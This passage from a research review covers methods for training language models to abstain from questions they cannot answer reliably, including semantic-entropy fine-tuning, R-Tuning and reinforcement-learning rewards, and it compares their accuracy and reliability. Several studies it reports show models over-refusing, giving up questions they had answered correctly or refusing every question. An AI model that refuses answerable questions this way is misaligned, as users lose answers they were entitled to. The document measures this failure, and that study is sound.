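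The choice of entailment model matters a lot for sentence-length answers. With DeBERTa, semantic entropy did worse than the original model in both Long-QA averages. The drop in performance was largest on BioASQ, where the DeBERTa version scored 0.438 in-distribution, compared with 0.353 for the Llama version, possibly because DeBERTa often fails to recognise when two biomedical sentences mean the same thing, which raises the entropy and causes needless refusals. The two versions scored similarly on short answers, so DeBERTa, the smaller entailment model, seems adequate there.

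### Where it helped and where it didn't

Across the 36 settings, the Llama version beat the untouched model in 30, tied in one and lost in five. Four of the losses came on TriviaQA. One of these, on short answers, was by less than one question in 500 (0.251 against 0.250). The other three came from models trained on sentences from BioASQ, Natural Questions or SQuAD, which scored between 0.210 and 0.223 on TriviaQA, against 0.192 for the untouched model.

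An AED of 0.192 means the model got about 81% of these questions right before fine-tuning, so abstaining could prevent few errors and risked losing many correct answers. The models trained on harder datasets were probably trained on more refusals and then over-abstained on these easier questions. This would fit the result for the model trained on TriviaQA sentences, which improved on its own dataset from 0.202 to 0.187.

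R-Tuning beat the Llama version in three settings, all out-of-distribution. Two used sentence models trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions or SQuAD, and the third used a short-answer model trained on BioASQ and tested on SQuAD. But R-Tuning's results varied more between training runs. The standard deviation of its AED reached 0.080 in one setting, while the Llama version's never exceeded 0.012.

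The largest gain was on short answers to SQuAD questions, where training on SQuAD itself lowered AED from 0.708 to 0.593, about 55% of the possible gain. The untouched model was right only 29% of the time here, and by AED it did no better than a model that refused every question. The index used by Jackson and colleagues separates the two clearly, giving about −42 to the untouched model and 0 to the one that refuses everything. (That index can be generous to refusal. In their own test, a model that never answered would have ranked fourth out of 36.)

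SQuAD is unusually hard without its passages because many of its questions were not written to stand alone. *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (2017) reports that, in a hand-labelled sample of 500 training questions, 67.4% made sense by themselves. Another 22.6% needed the article's title, such as "What individual is the school named after?", and 10% needed the paragraph, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?" Refusing these questions is sensible, but a model could learn to do it by detecting unnamed references such as "the school", without learning to judge what it knows. Some of the gain on SQuAD may come from this.

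SQuAD also counts twice in the out-of-distribution averages, once as the test set for the single-dataset models and again for the combined model. Without the combined model, the improvement over the untouched model falls from 4.5% to 2.7% for sentences and from 9.9% to 8.8% for short answers.

The in-distribution scores are somewhat inflated because the team chose each threshold on the same 500 validation questions that they used to report the results. R-Tuning has no threshold to tune, so it didn't get this advantage. The team didn't use the out-of-distribution test questions to choose the threshold. The average gains on those questions are about as large, so the choice of threshold probably explains little of the improvement over the untouched model.

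### Results across all thresholds

The best-threshold results depend on how AED weights wrong answers against missing ones. Tjandra and colleagues also plotted the number of correct answers against the number of wrong ones on out-of-distribution questions, for models trained at every threshold. A method is better on this plot if it gives more correct answers for the same number of wrong ones, regardless of how a reader weights the two kinds of failure.

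On sentences, the Llama version formed a frontier over the other training methods. This is the paper's strongest evidence that grouping answers by meaning helps, although the plot compares the trained models only with one another. The team conclude that the Llama version has a lower AED "no matter the uncertainty threshold", but this doesn't follow. A frontier means that, for each competitor, some model trained with semantic entropy does at least as well. A model with a badly chosen threshold can lie on the frontier and still have a high AED because it refuses too much.

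On short answers, no method formed a frontier. The team suggest that short answers vary less in wording, so weaker ways of measuring uncertainty work about as well. R-Tuning-U's results fit this explanation, since both of its Short-QA averages were within 0.012 of the Llama version's.

Tjandra and colleagues acknowledge that the model without fine-tuning sometimes does better than all the fine-tuned ones. They propose full fine-tuning on more data as a remedy, and repeating the threshold experiments to make the plots more reliable. They leave open whether the results hold for other models, or for answers as long as a paragraph or a biography.

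## Does it hold up in later tests, and what has been built on it?

In October 2025, An and Xu used the Oxford method, under the name SE-Tuning, as a baseline for their own method. Models trained with SE-Tuning did well on the kind of question they had been trained on and badly on everything else. An and Xu trained Llama3-8B-Instruct, which the Oxford team had also used, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ParaRel, the set of factual questions that Zhang and colleagues had used for R-Tuning. They then tested both models on ParaRel, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

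Their reliability score compares a model before and after training. A question is "known" if the model answered it correctly before training and "unknown" if it didn't.

| | Trained model is right | Trained model is wrong | Trained model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known question | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | $N_3$ |
| Unknown question | – | $N_4$ | $N_5$ |

Over-abstention is $N_3$. An and Xu compute two F1 scores, each the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For answering, precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of known questions it still gets right. For abstaining, precision is the share of refusals that fall on unknown questions, and recall is the share of unknown questions it refuses rather than answers wrongly. In terms of the table,

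$$F_{\mathrm{ans}}=\frac{2N_1}{2N_1+2N_2+N_3+N_4},\qquad F_{\mathrm{abs}}=\frac{2N_5}{2N_5+N_3+N_4}.$$

Reliability is the harmonic mean of these two, multiplied by 100. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero.

The table gives the results for Llama. "Prompt only" is the untouched model with a prompt that lets it say "I don't know". The AED before training is calculated as if the untouched model answered every question. The last column is calculated as if the trained model gave no wrong answers, so the true AED is at least this high.

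| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after SE-Tuning | Reliability, SE-Tuning | Reliability, prompt only | AED before | Lowest possible AED after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 48.8% | 45.9% | 76.6 | 63.2 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 24.0% | 47.7 | 44.5 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% | 9.4% | 40.0 | 53.0 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| SciQ | 65.3% | 9.2% | 31.0 | 54.5 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

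On all three unfamiliar datasets, the model had a worse AED after SE-Tuning than with no training, no matter how few wrong answers it gave. AED worsened only slightly on Natural Questions, where the original model was usually wrong anyway, but severely on TriviaQA and SciQ.

The refusals were also poorly targeted. If almost none of the trained model's correct answers were new, the published scores imply that it refused about 61% of the TriviaQA questions and answered about 15% wrongly. The original model had got only about 38% of the refused questions wrong, compared with 32% of the whole dataset. On SciQ the figures were 36% and 35%, so the refusals were little better than random.

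Qwen over-abstained too. Its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 51.7% to 10.7%, with a reliability of 45.4.

For Llama, prompting the model to admit ignorance beat SE-Tuning on Natural Questions and SciQ. For Qwen, SE-Tuning did better on those two datasets and prompting did better on TriviaQA. Results from prompting also depend on the wording and set-up. In a later comparison in *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the same Llama model scored only 10.4 on SciQ when prompted to abstain from uncertain questions. When Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to say "I don't know" when uncertain, it answered just 0.2% of the questions in PopQA, a dataset that emphasises little-known facts.

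### Why the results differ from the original ones

Tjandra and colleagues had also tested their models on unfamiliar datasets, where the Llama version improved AED on average. Its losses on TriviaQA were at most about 0.03. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

One is the training data. ParaRel is narrow, and a model trained on it could learn which ParaRel questions to refuse without learning much about its own uncertainty. An and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained R-Tuning on TriviaQA instead, using the same Llama model, and it reached a reliability of 58.7 on Natural Questions and 63.5 on SciQ, neither of which it had trained on. The R-Tuning model that An and Xu trained on ParaRel had scored 43.5 and 39.5. The comparison is imperfect, since the later study used a language model to mark answers and the earlier one matched strings, but the gap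 is large.

The prompts also differed. Tjandra and colleagues used five examples in their short-answer prompt, all with answers, and none in their sentence prompt. An and Xu tested SE-Tuning with a prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know" and showed three answers and three refusals. That prompt alone lowered Llama's accuracy before any SE-Tuning, from 68.4% to 55.3% on TriviaQA and from 37.1% to 18.1% on Natural Questions. It therefore accounts for a good part of the loss on Natural Questions, but only 9 of the 56 points lost on SciQ.

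An and Xu don't give the entropy threshold they used for SE-Tuning or say whether they tuned it. The Oxford team tried nine thresholds and kept the best. However, a badly chosen threshold would normally hurt performance on the training dataset too, and the model kept nearly all its accuracy on that dataset, ParaRel.

It also isn't clear which questions SE-Tuning was trained on. An and Xu removed questions with a semantic entropy below 1 before training, which excludes every question on which seven or more of the ten samples agreed. They did this because their own reinforcement-learning method needed it, and they don't make clear whether they also did it for SE-Tuning. If they did, the training data had no examples of answering a question on which the model's samples largely agreed, which would probably make the model abstain too often. SE-Tuning's high accuracy on ParaRel makes this less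 likely.

These results don't show that semantic entropy itself is the problem. In the same experiment, Llama's reliability under R-Tuning fell from 79.0 on ParaRel to between 39.5 and 49.5 elsewhere, and under R-Tuning-U from 75.2 to between 44.5 and 49.8. The three methods choose refusals differently, and one uses ground-truth labels, but all three then train the model to imitate a fixed set of answers and refusals, which may be the cause.

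In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) report that abstention training on data sorted by correctness, as in R-Tuning, cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%. They attribute the drop to two conflicts in the data.

Zhu and colleagues describe a "static conflict", which arises when the model's internal representations of two questions are nearly the same but it has to answer one and refuse the other. In their example, the model correctly answers which city has Chicago O'Hare International Airport but gets a question about Chicago Rockford International Airport wrong. It may end up refusing both. A "dynamic conflict" arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, it also improved on 69% of the questions where its correctness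 had been below 0.5 in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Targets set before training would still train the model to refuse many of those questions.

Their remedy, CRaFT, selects training examples by certainty as well as correctness. For open-ended questions, it measures certainty as the average similarity between ten sampled answers, an approach similar to semantic entropy. CRaFT keeps the most certain of the questions the model gets right and the least certain of those it gets wrong. It also drops questions the model got wrong but improved on in the trial round of fine-tuning. Adding certainty as a criterion reduced the overlap between the two groups in the model's representations. Static conflict might therefore be milder under SE-Tuning than under R-Tuning, although a hard threshold still gives opposite targets to questions that score just above and just below it. Dynamic conflict affects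 both methods equally, because both fix their targets in advance.

### Replacing fixed targets with rewards

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed targets by scoring what the model currently produces. An and Xu used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the model writes ten responses at temperature 1, each consisting of an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure". A reward function scores every response, and the algorithm compares each score with the average for that question:

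$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{10})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{10})}.$$

It then adjusts the model to make responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. At test time, An and Xu count "unsure" as an abstention.

They tried two rewards. GRPO-SE uses semantic entropy, which gives the whole question one uncertainty score. FiSCoRe (fine-grained semantic confidence reward) is their agreement-based reward. It scores each answer by the size of its group and favours "sure" only if that group holds at least five of the ten answers.

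In one of their examples, the FiSCoRe model was asked ten times for the juice arm of Coca-Cola and answered "maid" (for Minute Maid) six times, "simply" twice and "fanta" twice. Semantic entropy gives all ten answers the same score, 0.95. FiSCoRe can reward "sure" on the six correct answers and "unsure" on the other four, and the trained model marked them that way. The GRPO-SE model also gave six correct answers, but marked five of them "unsure".

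| Reliability, Llama | SE-Tuning | GRPO-SE | FiSCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 76.6 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| TriviaQA | 47.7 | 65.0 | 70.8 |
| Natural Questions | 40.0 | 49.5 | 61.3 |
| SciQ | 31.0 | 57.0 | 62.3 |

An and Xu trained GRPO-SE and SE-Tuning on the same data. GRPO-SE did slightly worse on ParaRel and much better everywhere else, and they credit reinforcement learning for the gains. But the output format changed too. A GRPO-SE model writes its answer before judging it, while an SE-Tuning model decides whether to refuse before writing anything. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the format from that of reinforcement learning.

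The improvement looks smaller when measured by AED. GRPO-SE answered 47.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly, which puts its AED at 0.37 or more, still worse than the untouched model's 0.32. FiSCoRe answered 61.7% correctly, and its AED is about 0.30 or slightly lower, a small gain over the untouched model.

FiSCoRe also needs labeled answers, which the original method did not. The model refused almost everything without a reward for matching the ground-truth answer, and that reward has four times the weight of the confidence reward. On ParaRel, the trained model's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 59.4%, so it was learning to answer better as well as when to abstain. The paper does not give the full reward for GRPO-SE, so it is hard to tell how much of FiSCoRe's lead comes from scoring answers individually and how much from the labels. FiSCoRe is also slower to run, because the model writes out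 an answer even when it will mark it "unsure". Generation took three to four times as long as with ordinary prompting.

### Other ways to use or replace the entropy score

In *UALIGN*, Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024) choose which questions get a refusal by correctness rather than semantic entropy. They sample ten answers to each question and make the target a refusal only if all ten are wrong. They also compute the semantic entropy of the answers and the share that are correct, and train two models to predict these numbers from the question alone. Both predictions go into the prompt of the model being taught when to refuse, and a separate reward model uses the two measures to assess whether that model's answers are right.

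The researchers removed each number in turn to test what it contributes. Precision here means the share of known questions answered correctly. Without semantic entropy, Llama-3-8B's average precision fell only from 70.7% to 70.2% on the three training datasets, but from 79.6% to 76.1% on an unfamiliar multilingual dataset. Removing the share of correct answers, which requires labels to compute, lowered precision more in both cases, to 67.5% and 74.3%. Semantic entropy therefore seems to help mainly with transfer to unfamiliar data, which fits what Kossen and colleagues found with probes.

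In *Purging the Gray Zone*, published in April 2026, An and colleagues train a probe on 10,000 labelled TriviaQA questions to predict from the model's hidden state whether it will answer correctly. Their method, GeoDe, then fine-tunes only on the quarter of the remaining questions where the probe is most confident. Discarding the ambiguous questions directly addresses the problem of similar questions with opposite targets. With Llama, and with the probe reading the hidden state at the end of the question, GeoDe reached a reliability of 77.1 on TriviaQA, 64.0 on Natural Questions and 68.3 on SciQ. Without the filter, fine-tuning on the probe's predictions reached 75.7, 62.5 and 64.5, so filtering added 1.4 to 3.8 points. The paper doesn't test SE-Tuning, so it leaves open whether dropping questions near the entropy threshold would have fixed it.

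Tjandra and colleagues had suggested using semantic entropy to calibrate models, meaning to train them to state probabilities that match how often they are right. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, do something close to this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measure how widely the sampled answers scatter using numerical representations of their meaning, so there is no need to sort the answers into groups. A formula fitted on labelled examples converts the result into a probability of error, $u_{\mathrm{cal}}$. The model then sees a question and an answer it has already given, reasons about its uncertainty and states its own estimate $u$, for which it receives the reward

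$$R=1-\max(0.05,\;|u-u_{\mathrm{cal}}|).$$

Estimates within five percentage points of the target all earn the maximum reward. The average gap between stated and actual error rates fell from 42.0% to 7.2% on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and from 32.2% to 3.15% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems the model had not trained on. Having the model state probabilities also means that the threshold doesn't have to be fixed during training.

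Abstention also requires a model to separate right answers from wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. A model that gave every maths problem the correct average error rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to withhold. With the entropy-based reward, the estimates separated right from wrong answers on GSM8K with an AUROC of only 0.667. Training directly on correctness labels gave a similar AUROC on GSM8K (0.669) and a slightly better one on the familiar datasets (0.834 against 0.815), but much worse calibration on both GSM8K and the familiar datasets.

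Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, drop the uncertainty measure altogether. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable value $r$ for "I don't know". If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $2p-1$ on average, so it should answer when

$$p>\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

With $r=0.3$, the model needs to be at least 65% sure to answer. On MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, this setting cut Qwen-3-4B-Instruct's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but also cut its correct answers from 67.5% to 48.0%. AED worsened from 0.33 to 0.37, while the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones rose from 35.0 to 37.7 points. Since the test set had only around 100 questions, differences this small could easily be chance.

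With the same reward, the smaller Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct refused every question. This is unsurprising, because refusing everything earns 0.3 per question, while answering everything would earn Granite −0.06, given that it got 46.8% right before training. For Qwen, answering everything earns 0.35, which is more than it would get by refusing everything.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach a model to refuse at all. On a set of open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there were hardly any refusals to reward, and after training with $r=-0.25$ it never refused. Jha and colleagues got round this by first fine-tuning the model on data in which a random 30% of the targets were refusals. After reinforcement learning with $r=-0.5$, wrong answers had fallen from 54% to 26% and correct ones from 46% to 35%. Choosing the refusals by R-Tuning's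 rule worked less well, with 34% wrong and 21% correct. The researchers put this down to the larger share of refusals, which was around 60% after fine-tuning and which the model never recovered from. Supervised refusal training may therefore still be useful as a first step, provided that refusals don't dominate it.

### How often leading models guess

The models in these experiments are small, and far behind the leading ones of late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures how often current models guess when they don't know. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort in September, the model's rate was 51%,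 down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model that abstains too often can still have a low rate, because the measure ignores how many correct answers it gives. The Llama model that An and Xu trained with SE-Tuning would have scored 19% or less by the same formula on TriviaQA, even though it lost about two-thirds of its correct answers. On the test's net score, which counts correct answers, Carbon led with 54. The test measures only what the models answer, so it doesn't show whether any of these companies train their models with semantic entropy.
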